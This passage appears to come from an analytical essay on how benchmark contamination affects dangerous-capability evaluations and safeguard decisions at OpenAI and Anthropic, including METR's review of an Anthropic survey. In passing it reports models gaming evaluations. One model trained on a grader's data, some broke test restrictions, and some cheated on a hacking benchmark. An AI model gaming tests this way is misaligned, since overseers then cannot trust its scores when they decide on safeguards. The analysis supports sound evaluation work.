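The direction of the error also matters for low scores. Suppose the model in the 200-question example had scored 55%, and the engineer then found leaked answers. Someone might argue that the leak makes the result more reassuring, because the model's score without the leak must be even lower.

That argument holds if the leaked answers match the grading key and the model gives the answers it knows instead of holding back. The developer must also have tested a version without refusal training or unlearning, and the alarm threshold must not depend on an earlier model's inflated score. A developer can check most of these conditions from its own records and transcripts. When a helpful-only model takes a public multiple-choice test with a fixed alarm threshold, it is reasonable to assume by default that any error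 from contamination raises the score.

Finding correct answers in the training data does not prove that the leak raised the model's score. For example, a model that would otherwise score 65% might get 95% on the tenth of the questions it has already seen, refuse another 15% of the questions, and perform normally on the remainder. Its overall score would be about 58%, which is below the threshold despite the leak.

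## Whether a false alarm is the cheaper mistake

When contamination raises a model's score on a test of dangerous capabilities, the usual error is a false alarm. Whether that error is safe depends on the last two premises of the argument. These are that crossing a danger threshold leads to safeguards, and that unnecessary safeguards do less harm than missing ones.

### How likely the danger has to be

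A developer with a suspect score doesn't know whether the model has the capability, but it can estimate the probability, q. Let F be the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. Applying safeguards is a mistake only if the model lacks the capability, so the expected cost of that mistake is (1 − q)F. Withholding them is a mistake only if the model has the capability, and the expected cost is qM. Safeguards are the cheaper choice when qM is greater than (1 − q)F, which rearranges to:

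q > F/(F + M)

The right-hand side is the break-even probability. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, this probability is 1/21, or about 4.8%. The developer should then apply the safeguards whenever it thinks the chance that the model is dangerous is higher than that, even if it thinks the model is probably harmless. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the break-even probability is 50%.

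M can be small even when the worst case is catastrophic, because most dangerous models might never contribute to an attack. Suppose that releasing a capable model without safeguards adds a 1-in-1,000 chance of an attack that causes $200 billion in damage, and that safeguards costing $10 million would prevent it. The expected damage from a miss is $200 million. Subtracting the $10 million saved on safeguards gives an M of $190 million, which is 19 times F, the cost of a false alarm. If the added chance were 1 in 10,000, M would equal F and the break-even probability would be 50%. Below 1 in 20,000, the safeguards would cost more than the expected damage they prevent, even for a model that certainly had the capability.

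These numbers are invented, and any real estimate would be very uncertain. F could be far more than $10 million for a product with many users. F also depends on the threshold, since a false alarm at OpenAI's Critical level could halt development for a time. A miss at that level also does more harm, so the ratio between the two costs could be higher or lower.

### One hundred models

Suppose a developer tests 100 models, 30 of which have the dangerous capability. The test catches 95% of those, or 28.5 on average, and for simplicity this rate is the same whether or not the test is contaminated. It wrongly flags 5% of the other 70 models when it is clean and 30% when it is contaminated.

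| | Clean test | Contaminated test |
|---|---|---|
| True crossings | 28.5 | 28.5 |
| False alarms | 3.5 | 21 |
| Chance that a model over the line has the capability | 89% | 58% |
| Models below the line | 68 | 50.5 |
| Chance that a model below the line has the capability | 2.2% | 3.0% |

With a break-even probability of 4.8%, the developer should apply safeguards if a model crosses the threshold on either test. Contamination greatly weakens the evidence but does not change the decision. It would change the decision only if the break-even probability were between 58% and 89%, which would mean that a miss is between 12% and 74% as bad as a false alarm.

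A company might see its own losses that way. A false alarm would lose it customers and delay its releases, while strangers would suffer most of the harm from a miss. If it counted only its own losses and put M at half of F, its break-even probability would be 67%, so it would act on a clean crossing but ignore a contaminated one.

Before testing, each model has a 30% chance of having the capability, above the 4.8% at which safeguards are justified, so the test is mainly useful for clearing models. A score below the line lowers that chance enough to release the model without safeguards. The clean test clears 68 models and the contaminated one only 50.5, so contamination causes 17.5 more false alarms, at a total cost of 17.5F. That is less than the 20F cost of one more miss, provided that the developer doesn't respond by dismissing scores above the line. Even if the test were so contaminated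 that it flagged harmless and dangerous models equally often, a model that crossed the line would still have a 30% chance of being dangerous, which is enough to justify safeguards.

The conclusion is more sensitive to the assumption that 30 of the models are dangerous. If only one in 100 were, a model that crossed the threshold on the clean test would have a 16% chance of having the capability, and one that crossed it on the contaminated test would have only a 3.1% chance. Safeguards would then be justified after a crossing on the clean test but not after one on the contaminated test. A crossing on the contaminated test justifies safeguards only if at least about 1.6 models in 100 have the capability.

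A rate that low might fit a developer of small models, but it is hard to defend for a company whose models are approaching a threshold. In February 2025, for example, OpenAI described its models as on the cusp of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats.

### Safeguards without proof

Several company decisions from 2025 and early 2026 support the premise that crossing a capability threshold brings safeguards. In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and operate a computer. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) explains that the company treated the model as High capability in biology and chemistry without definitive evidence that it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Earlier models had come close to the threshold, and OpenAI reasoned that several small improvements could together carry a model over it.

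Contamination played a small part in that assessment. In one of the tests, models have to fix errors in published laboratory protocols. OpenAI's earlier model o3 had scored 43% with web browsing, just above the human expert median of 42%. After OpenAI did more to remove contamination, o3's score fell below that median. ChatGPT agent scored highest on the cleaned-up test but was also below the median. OpenAI applied the safeguards anyway, partly because of other evidence. For instance, specialists from the biosecurity group SecureBio had given the agent ten hard questions that depended on searching the scientific literature. It answered four correctly, compared with an average of 1.5 for o3.

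Three weeks later, OpenAI treated the main reasoning model in GPT-5 as High capability in biology and chemistry, and its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives the same precautionary explanation. The safeguards already existed, so extending them to another model was probably less burdensome than introducing them had been.

OpenAI first designated a model High in cybersecurity in February 2026, when it gave that rating to the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Two months earlier, it had judged the predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, to be below High. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025), the older model was strong but made too many mistakes for the sustained operations that define the threshold. The newer model was the first to pass the alarm line on all three of the company's main hacking tests, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). OpenAI regards passing all three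 as necessary for High capability but not sufficient. It was not certain that the model had High capability but could not rule it out, so it applied the safeguards.

The two models differed clearly on one of those tests, a set of simulated computer networks. GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 12 of 15 scenarios and GPT-5.2-Codex in 8. They were much closer on CVE-Bench, the test OpenAI uses to measure consistency, with scores of 90% and 87%. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the gap amounts to about three attempts out of 102. Chance could easily produce a gap that small, and so could the kind of cheating CAISI found on its own version of the benchmark. OpenAI doesn't attribute the difference to cheating in either model's card, but a small amount of cheating could have moved a model over such a line.

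OpenAI also scores its biology tests in a way that makes false alarms more likely. When it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, it counts refusals and deliberately limited answers as successes. Such responses made up 30% of one earlier model's answers on a test of practical laboratory knowledge. The model would probably have answered some of those questions wrong, so this method can overstate its ability, but it prevents refusals from hiding a capability.

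Anthropic made a similar decision in May 2025 when it released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of protections against misuse and theft. According to its report *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had started preparing these protections before it needed them. Anthropic acknowledged in its announcement that it had not yet determined whether the model required them. Its policy at the time required stronger protections for any model it had not yet shown to be sufficiently far below a threshold, so doubt about a test result was a reason to use safeguards. Anthropic reserved the right to remove the protections if later tests showed that the model did not need them.

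Another reason to prefer false alarms is that a company can later withdraw needless safeguards, but it can't take back help that a model has already given to an attacker.

These decisions show that companies will act without proof, but they are weaker evidence of what a company does when someone blames a threshold crossing on contamination. OpenAI and Anthropic were uncertain about what the models could do, and neither cited a leaked test as a reason to disregard a result. Some of the most important biology tests had never been published, which made that excuse harder to use. The companies had also already prepared safeguards, so acting was easier than it would have been for a developer caught by surprise.

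### A rating that nobody can check

In one case, OpenAI raised the risk rating of deep research, a model it released in February 2025, because of the model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that OpenAI later abandoned as contaminated. The benchmark has 500 programming problems taken from public software projects. For each problem, a model receives a description and has to change the code so that it passes hidden tests.

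OpenAI used the benchmark because it tracked "model autonomy" as a separate category of risk. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) calls the ability to complete software engineering tasks autonomously a key component of Medium risk in that category. When OpenAI assessed deep research, it singled out the model's SWE-bench Verified performance as the reason for raising it to Medium. It did not rate the model High because the model did poorly on tests of realistic AI research.

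The rating seems to have placed little burden on OpenAI. The rules at the time allowed it to deploy models rated Medium or lower once it had applied safeguards, so it could still release deep research. The model was also rated Medium in the other three categories, and OpenAI cited all four ratings, along with the growing ability of its models, as reasons to strengthen its protections. Most of the measures it listed, such as filtering dangerous material from training data and monitoring for misuse, addressed other risks. The one most closely tied to autonomy was research into how a model might copy itself out of the company's control or improve itself. OpenAI didn't say how much the measures cost, but much of the work would probably have gone ahead without the autonomy rating.

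A year later, OpenAI stopped using the benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports two defects with opposite effects. The first was contamination. For some tasks, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could all reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem description. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible from the description alone. On one of these, its reasoning drew on knowledge of the software's release notes. If memory explained all 31 successes, it added 6.2 points to the score.

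The other defect lowered scores. OpenAI had software engineers examine 138 problems that o3 did not solve reliably in 64 attempts. At least 59.4% of them had serious flaws, such as hidden tests that required a particular function name that wasn't in the problem description. A model could write a sound solution to one of these roughly 82 problems, which make up 16% of the benchmark, and still fail.

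Deep research ran on an early version of o3, so either defect could have affected its score. If contamination added more points than the flawed tests removed, the Medium rating may have been a false alarm. If the flawed tests removed more, the model was better at programming than its score suggested. The audit doesn't show which effect was larger because its contamination checks used newer models, and nobody has published a clean score for deep research.

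An uncontaminated score might not be enough anyway, because the deep research system card does not give a SWE-bench Verified score that separates Low from Medium. OpenAI has since dropped both levels and no longer tracks autonomy in the same form. Even if the company still has the old model and tests it on new problems, it would have to reconstruct the earlier standard to classify the result.

Replacing the benchmark didn't solve the problem for long. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set of programming tasks that showed fewer signs of contamination. It later withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Some tests reject correct solutions, and others accept incomplete ones. OpenAI warned that such flaws can distort decisions under its Preparedness Framework.

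### What needless safeguards cost

The best public evidence on the downsides of safeguards comes from Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026 with almost all biology questions blocked. When a classifier (a small AI system that screens requests) flagged a question, an older and less capable model answered it. The restrictions were probably not a response to a false alarm, since Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) concludes that the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. But users with harmless questions would have faced the same restrictions if that conclusion had been wrong.

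The restrictions extended well beyond dangerous work. Users reported that Fable 5 would not explain how a caterpillar becomes a butterfly or list open questions in cancer research (NDTV Profit, *Claude Fable 5 AI Model Refuses To Explain Caterpillar Metamorphosis Into Butterfly*, 2026). In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi estimated that the safeguards for biology, cybersecurity and AI development together affected around 5% of a typical user's requests. He argued that the realistic alternative was to use the older model for everything.

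Anthropic similarly defended broad blocking by arguing that it gave most users access sooner, because waiting for better classifiers would have delayed the whole product by weeks or months. The blocking was also partly temporary. In August, Anthropic retrained the classifier on more detailed rules and cut biology-related blocks by about 85%. But Fable 5 still sent questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to an older model, which made it unsuitable for professional biology research.

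So F is largest when safeguards are new and crude, and a developer can reduce it by preparing precise safeguards in advance. F is hard to measure even afterwards, because a company may never learn whether a request it refused was legitimate. In 2026 Anthropic closed the accounts of researchers whose activity resembled work on biological weapons, including one who wanted help with a grant proposal on modifying the chikungunya virus. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* reports that the company could not tell whether they intended harm. The researchers had hidden their location and purpose, so the company had grounds for suspicion beyond the subject of their work.

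In security work, a false alarm can cause some of the harm that safeguards are meant to prevent. Defenders use many of the same techniques as attackers, and if safeguards stop a defender from finding a flaw, an attacker may find it first. Anthropic did not let Fable 5 users search for software vulnerabilities at first. It lifted that restriction in the next version, and Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* estimates that the updated cybersecurity safeguards interrupt an average programming session about 60% less often. The safeguards still redirect penetration testing, in which specialists attack a system with its owner's permission.

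Defenders lose less from a delay when the alarm is false, because the model they are waiting for lacks the exceptional hacking ability they most need. Developers can also reduce the loss by giving vetted users fuller access. OpenAI started such a program alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, and asks people who often use its riskier security functions to verify their identity. It also sends some high-risk requests to a less capable model, but OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* predicts that these measures will affect only a very small share of traffic. This is a company's forecast about its own product, but it suggests much less disruption than Fable 5's biology restrictions caused at first.

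False alarms can also make people less willing to believe later warnings. Fable 5's refusals became a running joke, according to The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* (2026). In *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, a guest post for Cremieux, an anonymous biologist accuses Anthropic of making strong claims about biological danger without good public evidence that it understands biology. The biologist fears that such claims could lead to harsh regulation and slow the discovery of new treatments.

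The complaint about evidence has some merit. On the contaminated test in the 100-model example, 42% of alarms are false, and outsiders who see only the safeguards can't tell which ones. But lost credibility would have to do great harm to reverse the decision. Suppose every false alarm caused people to ignore one later warning about a dangerous model. The harm from a false alarm would rise from F to F + M, or 21F when M is 20 times F. The break-even probability would then be about 51%, still below the 58% chance of true capability after a contaminated crossing. A false alarm that discredited several later warnings could reverse the decision.

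Careful wording probably helps. When OpenAI says it lacks definitive evidence and is acting as a precaution, a later finding that the model was harmless does not show that the company was wrong to act. But such wording can also confuse people. A commenter on *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* asked how a model that has reached ASL-3 differs from one that Anthropic only treats as if it had.

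Repeated false alarms may also create pressure to raise the alarm line. Some Fable 5 users threatened to cancel their subscriptions, and a company that expects such complaints has a reason to want fewer models to cross the line. Anthropic responded by making its classifier more precise, which reduced the burden on users without changing its assessment of the model. Where possible, this is better than raising the line, because a higher line also misses more of the models that are dangerous.

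In the 100-model example, raising the line enough to cut false alarms on the contaminated test from 21 back to 3.5 would save 17.5F. Each additional miss costs 20F, so the change would be worthwhile only if it caused fewer than 0.9 additional misses. The test would still have to catch at least 92% of the dangerous models, compared with 95% before. If it caught only 80%, the 4.5 additional misses would cost 90F.

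Raising the threshold is also a poor correction because contamination varies between models. Suppose a developer raises its threshold from 60% to 65% after several models that had seen leaked answers cause false alarms. If the next model has seen none of the questions and scores 62%, it will pass without review, even though its ability alone would have put it over the original threshold.

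## How doubts about contamination can cancel a real warning

A contaminated hazard test does limited harm if the developer applies safeguards to every model that crosses the danger threshold. It can do far more harm if the developer treats contamination as grounds for ignoring the result, and there is reason to expect this. A model might have seen almost any test, and detectors rarely settle whether it did. The developer also decides the model's rating, and usually saves time and money by choosing a lower one. It could therefore explain away nearly any result it disliked, including one from a model that really is above the threshold.

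### How much a possible leak explains

It is hard to rule out that a model has been exposed to a test. Copies of public benchmarks spread quickly, and according to *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026), even a test with restricted access may reach a model indirectly. One route is distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs.

Developers can also be wrong about their own training data. In November 2025, Anthropic stated that the only items it had used to train Claude Opus 4.5 from ARC-AGI-1, a test of visual puzzles, were the public training items. It then corrected the statement, because it had also trained the model on public test items, and replaced a chart of scores on the public test items with scores from a semi-private set that it had not used for training.

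But the higher the score, the larger the leak needed to explain it. Under the earlier assumptions of a 60% line and 95% accuracy on exposed items, a model with a clean score below 60% can reach 63% only if it saw more than about 9% of the test, and 80% only if it saw more than 57%. Anyone who blames contamination for an 80% score is therefore claiming that most of the test leaked. Contamination is a more plausible explanation for scores just over the line, where a small leak is enough.

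It is easy to skip this step and treat a possible leak as the explanation for a high score. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue that contamination can rarely be ruled out, and they concede that this doesn't mean every high score is contaminated. Yet they soon attribute good benchmark performance in general to overlap between training data and tests. Their argument is about whether machines can ever match human intelligence, but a company could make the same unsupported inference when deciding whether to release a particular dangerous model.

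### What detectors can settle

*The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) tests three leading detection methods on models that had gone through several stages of further training, as commercial models do. The methods solved 201 of 335 detection tasks, or 60%. None could reliably identify which part of a benchmark a developer had used for training. This matters because many benchmarks have a practice part, which developers may train on, and a test part, which they should not.

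The results are poor partly because many detectors look for text to which the model assigns an unusually high probability, a signal that training on human feedback can erase. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of language-model research, notes this problem and describes experiments where training on altered test items improved performance almost as much as training on clean data from the same field. A search for exact copies could therefore miss exposure that matters. A review of 55 studies, which Landgrebe and Smith cite, found no method consistently reliable across types of contamination, stages of training and levels of access to the model.

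A positive result from a contamination detector is also inconclusive. It may show that the model saw some of the test items, but not how many points it gained from them. If dangerous and harmless models learn from the same web pages, a perfect detector would flag both, and a company that dismissed every flagged threshold crossing would dismiss the true ones along with the false ones. The company needs to estimate what the model would have scored if it hadn't seen the items.

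When a check for contamination is inconclusive, someone who wants to release the model can say that nobody has ruled out contamination, and someone who wants safeguards can say that nobody has found any. Running more detectors can make this worse. If each of five detectors wrongly flags 10% of clean models, and their errors are independent, at least one will flag a clean model 41% of the time. A company that runs all five and reports only one that flagged contamination will often have a technical-looking reason to doubt a sound result.

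*The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* concludes that records of the training data are still the best basis for claims about contamination, with statistical detection as supporting evidence. Developers hold those records, so outsiders usually have to rely on developers' accounts of them.

### Who gains and who decides

A developer gains most from a lower rating when the safeguards are new, expensive or likely to delay a release. It gains little when the safeguards already exist, which may be part of the reason OpenAI and Anthropic have accepted higher ratings without proof. Missing a dangerous capability could also hurt the company, since an attack that used its model could bring lawsuits and regulation. But these losses are uncertain and would come later, while a delayed release costs money immediately.

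The assumption that the developer decides clearly holds at OpenAI and Anthropic, although Anthropic has an internal check. Anthropic says that when it tested Claude Opus 4.6, its Alignment Stress Testing team independently reviewed and criticized the capability findings before the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided. Such a team can catch poor reasoning, but its members work for the company whose product they are judging.

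### The same audit, planned and unplanned

If a company never corrected scores that crossed a capability threshold, it would have to act on scores it knew were wrong. But it is hard to tell a legitimate correction from a discount that someone chose after seeing the result.

Suppose two companies give the same model the same 200 questions, and it scores 63% at both. Both then audit the test, find that 30 questions had leaked, and estimate a corrected score of 57.4%. Before the test, the first company had recorded that it would audit every result and base the rating on the corrected score. It had also recorded how it would decide which questions had leaked. The second company ordered its audit only after seeing the 63%.

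If the second company would have run the same audit whatever the score, the two audits are equally good evidence about this model. But an outsider can't know that. A stricter definition of a leak would have flagged only three questions and left the estimate at 62.5%, above the line. Unlike the first company, the second already knew the score when it chose its definition, so it could pick the looser one to allow the release. A reader should therefore give the second audit less weight, even though its conclusion may be correct.

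When there is no prior record, it helps to ask what a correction changed. Anthropic's tests of AI research skills used to include two restricted versions of a task in which the model has to speed up a piece of code. By the time it tested Claude Opus 4.5, the company had found that its test setup often led models to break the restrictions, which inflated their scores. It stopped treating those versions as reliable but kept the unrestricted version, on which Opus 4.5 passed the threshold. Since the model still passed the threshold after the correction, there is little reason to suspect the company's motive for making it.

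A later case involved something close to contamination. During testing on a forecasting task, Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic described in April 2026, found the data that the grader would use and trained on it. *Section 2*, a page of unofficial notes on the model's system card, reports that Anthropic excluded the affected trials. The final result was an average error of 4.55, where lower is better. Anthropic's human baseline on the hardest version of the task had been 5.3 when it tested Opus 4.6. Here too, the model apparently still passed the threshold after the exclusion, since its error was lower than the human baseline.

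### Checking only the unwelcome results

The second company's policy would bias its decisions even if every audit were honest and used the same method. Suppose a model has a 61% chance of answering each question correctly, which puts its true ability just above the 60% line. On a single test of 200 questions, its score will fall below the line by chance about 36% of the time, so the company classifies the model correctly about 64% of the time.

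Now suppose the company retests the model on 200 new, equally difficult questions whenever it scores above the line, and lets the second score decide. The model then has to score above the line twice, which happens only 41% of the time. If the company instead retested the model only when it scored below the line, the model would end up above the line 87% of the time. If the company always ran both tests and combined the scores, it would end up above the line about 68% of the time.

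The questions are fair in all these versions, and nobody misreports a score. The results differ because the company audits only scores that cross the threshold. It finds the leaks that raised scores but misses the faults that lowered them, such as the model refusing some questions or a faulty grader rejecting correct answers. Even if all its published corrections were accurate, its list of safe models would still contain too many dangerous ones.

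### What dismissals cost

In the 100-model example, 30 of the models are dangerous and a miss costs 20F, where F is the cost of a false alarm. The totals depend on how the developer responds to a crossing:

| Test and response | Misses | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean test, safeguards after every crossing | 1.5 | 3.5 | 33.5F |
| Contaminated test, safeguards after every crossing | 1.5 | 21 | 51F |
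| Contaminated test, half of all crossings dismissed | 15.75 | 10.5 | 325.5F |

In the last row, the developer dismisses half of the crossings, regardless of whether they are true. This halves the false alarms, from 21 to 10.5, but it also releases 14.25 dangerous models that the test had caught. The total cost is more than six times that of acting on every crossing. Putting safeguards on all 100 models without testing them would have cost less, at 70F.

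Contamination by itself raises the loss by 17.5F compared with the clean test, and the dismissals add another 274.5F. A seemingly harmless leak that only raises scores can therefore lead to large losses if it gives the developer a reason to disregard the test.

A competent audit would do better than chance. Suppose it removes 80% of the false alarms, or 16.8 of the 21, and so avoids a loss of 16.8F. Each true crossing it wrongly dismisses adds a loss of 20F, so the audit reduces the total loss only if it dismisses fewer than 0.84 of the 28.5 true crossings, or about 3%. If it dismissed 10%, the added loss would be 57F, more than three times the loss avoided.

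The permitted error rate depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. If it were only five times as bad, the audit could wrongly dismiss almost 12% of the true crossings and still break even. Nobody has shown that a contamination audit can meet even that standard on hazard tests. Detectors that solve 60% of their tasks don't come close, although a developer with full training records and a good estimate of the clean score might.

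### No clear case on record

There appears to be no well-documented public case of a developer citing contamination to dismiss a score that crossed a capability threshold. This is weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because if a company discounted a score internally, the public might see only a statement that the model was below the threshold. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, complains that companies usually don't explain why strong results indicate safety or what result would change their minds. Without those explanations, an outsider could easily miss that a score had been discounted.

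Companies do volunteer doubts about scores that make their models look good. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 99.79% on a 2025 high-school mathematics competition, and Anthropic warned that contamination may have inflated the result. No safeguard depended on that score, so the warning did little more than weaken a claim about the model's mathematical ability. It shows that Anthropic looks for contamination and admits to it, but not how the company would handle contamination that could affect a release.

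### Claude Opus 4.6

The closest case is Anthropic's decision in February 2026 that Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold for automating AI research. The threshold was then the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. Anthropic had set cutoff scores on a series of tests as a simple way to rule out that ability. A model that scored below them almost certainly couldn't do the job, and one that scored above them would need closer scrutiny.

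Opus 4.6 passed most of the thresholds. It scored 0.6124 on a set of small research projects, where the threshold was 0.6. It made the training of a small language model 34 times faster, well above the threshold of 4 times. On the code optimization task, it achieved a 190-fold speedup with the standard setup and a 427-fold speedup with an experimental one. Anthropic estimated that a 300-fold speedup would take a human expert about 40 hours. The model fell short on some tasks, including the harder part of a compiler-writing test.

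Anthropic's stated reason for setting these results aside was saturation, by which it meant that the tests could no longer rule out the threshold. This is looser than the usual meaning, which is that scores are so close together, often near the top of the scale, that a test no longer separates stronger models from weaker ones. Saturation in the usual sense is common. Ulurmak and Kurban cite an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks that found high or very high saturation in 29. But some of Anthropic's tests could still separate models. On the language-model training task, Opus 4.5 had managed a speedup of about 17 times, and Mythos Preview later reached 52.

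Contamination would have been a poor reason to dismiss the results in any case, because most of these tests were internal. The one public test was a hard subset of SWE-bench Verified, the programming benchmark that OpenAI stopped using the same month because of contamination and faulty tests. Opus 4.6 solved an average of 21.24 of the subset's 45 problems, just below the 22.5 mark for a lower threshold.

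Anthropic's reasoning was sound but incomplete. The tests cover well-defined tasks that take hours, while a researcher has to manage vague projects for weeks and decide what matters, so a model can pass the tests and still be unable to do the job. Anthropic had made the same argument about Opus 4.5 three months earlier and predicted that the pattern would continue, so it did not invent the argument for Opus 4.6. But even if passing the tests doesn't show that a model is dangerous, it doesn't show that the model is safe either, so Anthropic needed other evidence.

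That evidence came mainly from a survey of 16 technical employees. Anthropic asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher in their area, given three months of improvements to the tools around it. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do it. Some of the last five had given other answers that seemed inconsistent, so Anthropic contacted all five. It reported that they had either had an easier or different threshold in mind, or had become more pessimistic on reflection. It gave the final result as zero out of 16.

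This is a small, well-documented case of selective scrutiny. Anthropic had a reasonable motive for the follow-up, but it did not describe any similar check of the other 11. If two of those had pictured a harder threshold than the policy's, nobody would have found out.

The survey also had no preset decision rule, although the previous one did. For Opus 4.5, Anthropic had decided that it could rule out the capability threshold if fewer than half of the participants thought the model could fully automate a junior researcher's job and the median estimate of its productivity boost was below threefold. Opus 4.6 would have met both conditions on the original answers, without any follow-up, since five of 16 participants (31%) thought it could automate the job and the median estimate was twofold. Keeping the rule would have made the decision easier to defend, though the rule was lenient. It would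 have allowed Anthropic to rule out the threshold even if seven of 16 participants thought the model could do a junior researcher's job.

The decision probably changed little in practice. If the model had reached the threshold, Anthropic would have needed a level of security it already had and a written case that it had reduced the risks from a model pursuing its own goals. It had promised to write such reports for later frontier models anyway, and it published the one for Opus 4.6 on 10 February. Anthropic also admitted that the argument for ruling out the threshold was "more tenuous than for any previous model", which makes it unlikely that the company was looking for an excuse.

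Anthropic changed another threshold in the same document. In one trial, experts used the model to write a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus, and graders counted the critical failures out of a possible 18. Anthropic had set an average below 4.5 as an important warning sign, but lowered the threshold to 1.8, saying this better reflected the obstacles to carrying out such a protocol in a laboratory. Protocols written with Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 critical failures, so the change made no difference at first. Those written with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3, according to *Claude Mythos Preview*, another page of the unofficial notes, which would have fallen below the old threshold but not the new one.

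The new line may be the better one. Anthropic had said in 2025 that the old line was very conservative and might change. It published the new one about two months before the Mythos Preview results, so it is hard to argue that Anthropic fitted the line to that score. Still, a later result that would have raised an alarm under the old line passed under the new one, and outsiders who doubt Anthropic's reason for the change have no simple way to check it.

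### METR's review

Anthropic repeated its conclusion in a Risk Report the same month. There, it rated the risk of a catastrophe from automated research as "very low" and wrote that none of the survey participants believed the model met the threshold. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reviewed that part of the report. In a May summary, METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to show it, and would probably have disagreed based on that evidence alone.

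METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) reports that the lowest answer available on the survey's key question was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who saw a 45% chance that the model could replace a researcher had to give the same answer as one who saw no chance at all. Even if every respondent had answered "unlikely", the risk could still have been large.

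The survey's wording may also have led employees to give lower answers. Its title mentioned the safety level at stake, and employees read in the introduction that their answers would be a main input in ruling that level in or out. The most important question appeared under a heading about capabilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR also doubted that employees could accurately judge AI's effect on their own work, because it had found in experiments on programmers' productivity how hard this is.

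METR thought the follow-ups could have biased the result, since people may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey. It saw no sign of strong pressure, though it had read only summaries of the exchanges, and it treated this as a minor issue. It was more troubled to learn that one of the five had never directly said the model was below the threshold. Anthropic had counted that person as a no because the original answer was clearly about something else. The accurate result was 15 out of 16, with one answer missing.

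METR also raised a broader objection, that ruling out full automation doesn't rule out the danger of AI dramatically speeding up research. AI could do this without replacing every researcher, for example by running all the experiments while people chose the direction.

METR was persuaded mostly by evidence from outside the Risk Report. METR's own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research in key fields, and after months of public use there were no credible reports that it had. This supports the conclusion, but Anthropic didn't have the evidence from public use when it released the model in February. METR's independence was also limited, because Anthropic could veto publication of the review. The review was published without redactions, and METR wants to restrict the veto to removing sensitive information.

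Other critics also separated the decision from the process. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi thought Anthropic was right to release the model with its existing level of safeguards but warned that its process was "breaking down" and might give the wrong answer for a later model. Stein-Perlman had already noticed in 2025 that Anthropic applied the label "saturated" loosely. When Anthropic assessed Claude Sonnet 3.7, it called one biology test saturated and no longer valid for ruling out danger. In its report on the Claude 4 models, it said they scored below the threshold on that test and did not mention the earlier judgment.

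### What Anthropic changed

METR expected Anthropic to correct the survey summary in the Risk Report and prepared a second version of its review on that assumption. Anthropic also broadened its evidence. In the Mythos Preview system card, it discussed the survey alongside examples of the model's mistakes, a trend line of model capabilities and external test results.

The new survey had 18 participants, only two more than the old one. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so with three months of improvements to its tools. This time, Anthropic kept these answers in the published result. It published the results in April, the month before METR published its review, which recommended a larger sample and finer answer options.

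A similar problem arose with the trend line after Anthropic replaced its threshold with one about the pace of progress. *claude mythos preview*, a third set of unofficial notes, describes the new threshold as compressing two years of progress into one. With Mythos Preview, the trend became between 1.86 and 4.3 times as steep, depending on the calculation, a range that includes a doubling. Anthropic attributed the change to human research and concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold, though with less confidence than before.

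That explanation is plausible, since AI developers have many ways to improve a model. But it has the same structure as a claim of contamination. A measure moved closer to the danger threshold, and the developer offered a harmless cause and held most of the evidence about it.

In June, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 remained well below its human engineers and followed the expected trend. METR's testing was consistent with that, which gave Anthropic more outside support than before. In August, Anthropic again found that its models did not meet the research threshold, but it was less confident than in earlier reports, according to an article carried by Webull. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi complained that Anthropic had by then conceded versions of several of his objections without changing its conclusions.

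## Three ways to check a suspect result

A developer that doubts a score can check it instead of simply accepting or discarding it. It can work out whether the suspect answers could change the decision, test the model on new items, or remove the suspect items and recalculate the score. OpenAI and Anthropic have described such checks in enough detail to show what each one proves and how it can fail.

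### Counting suspect answers both ways

The simplest check is to score the test twice, first counting every success, then counting any success that a leak might explain as a failure. If leaks can only raise a score, and the developer has found every suspect success, the score the model would have got without leaks lies between the two.

In the 200-question example, the model scored 63% against a 60% line. If three questions had leaked and the model got all three right, the strict score, which counts leaked questions as wrong, is 123 out of 200, or 61.5%. That is still above the line, so the leak doesn't change the result. If 30 questions had leaked and the model got 28 of them right, the strict score is 49%. The clean score could then be anywhere from 49% to 63%, so the check can't show whether the model would have crossed the line without the leak.

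A low score is easier to deal with, because nobody has to decide which answers were suspect if the generous score is already below the threshold.

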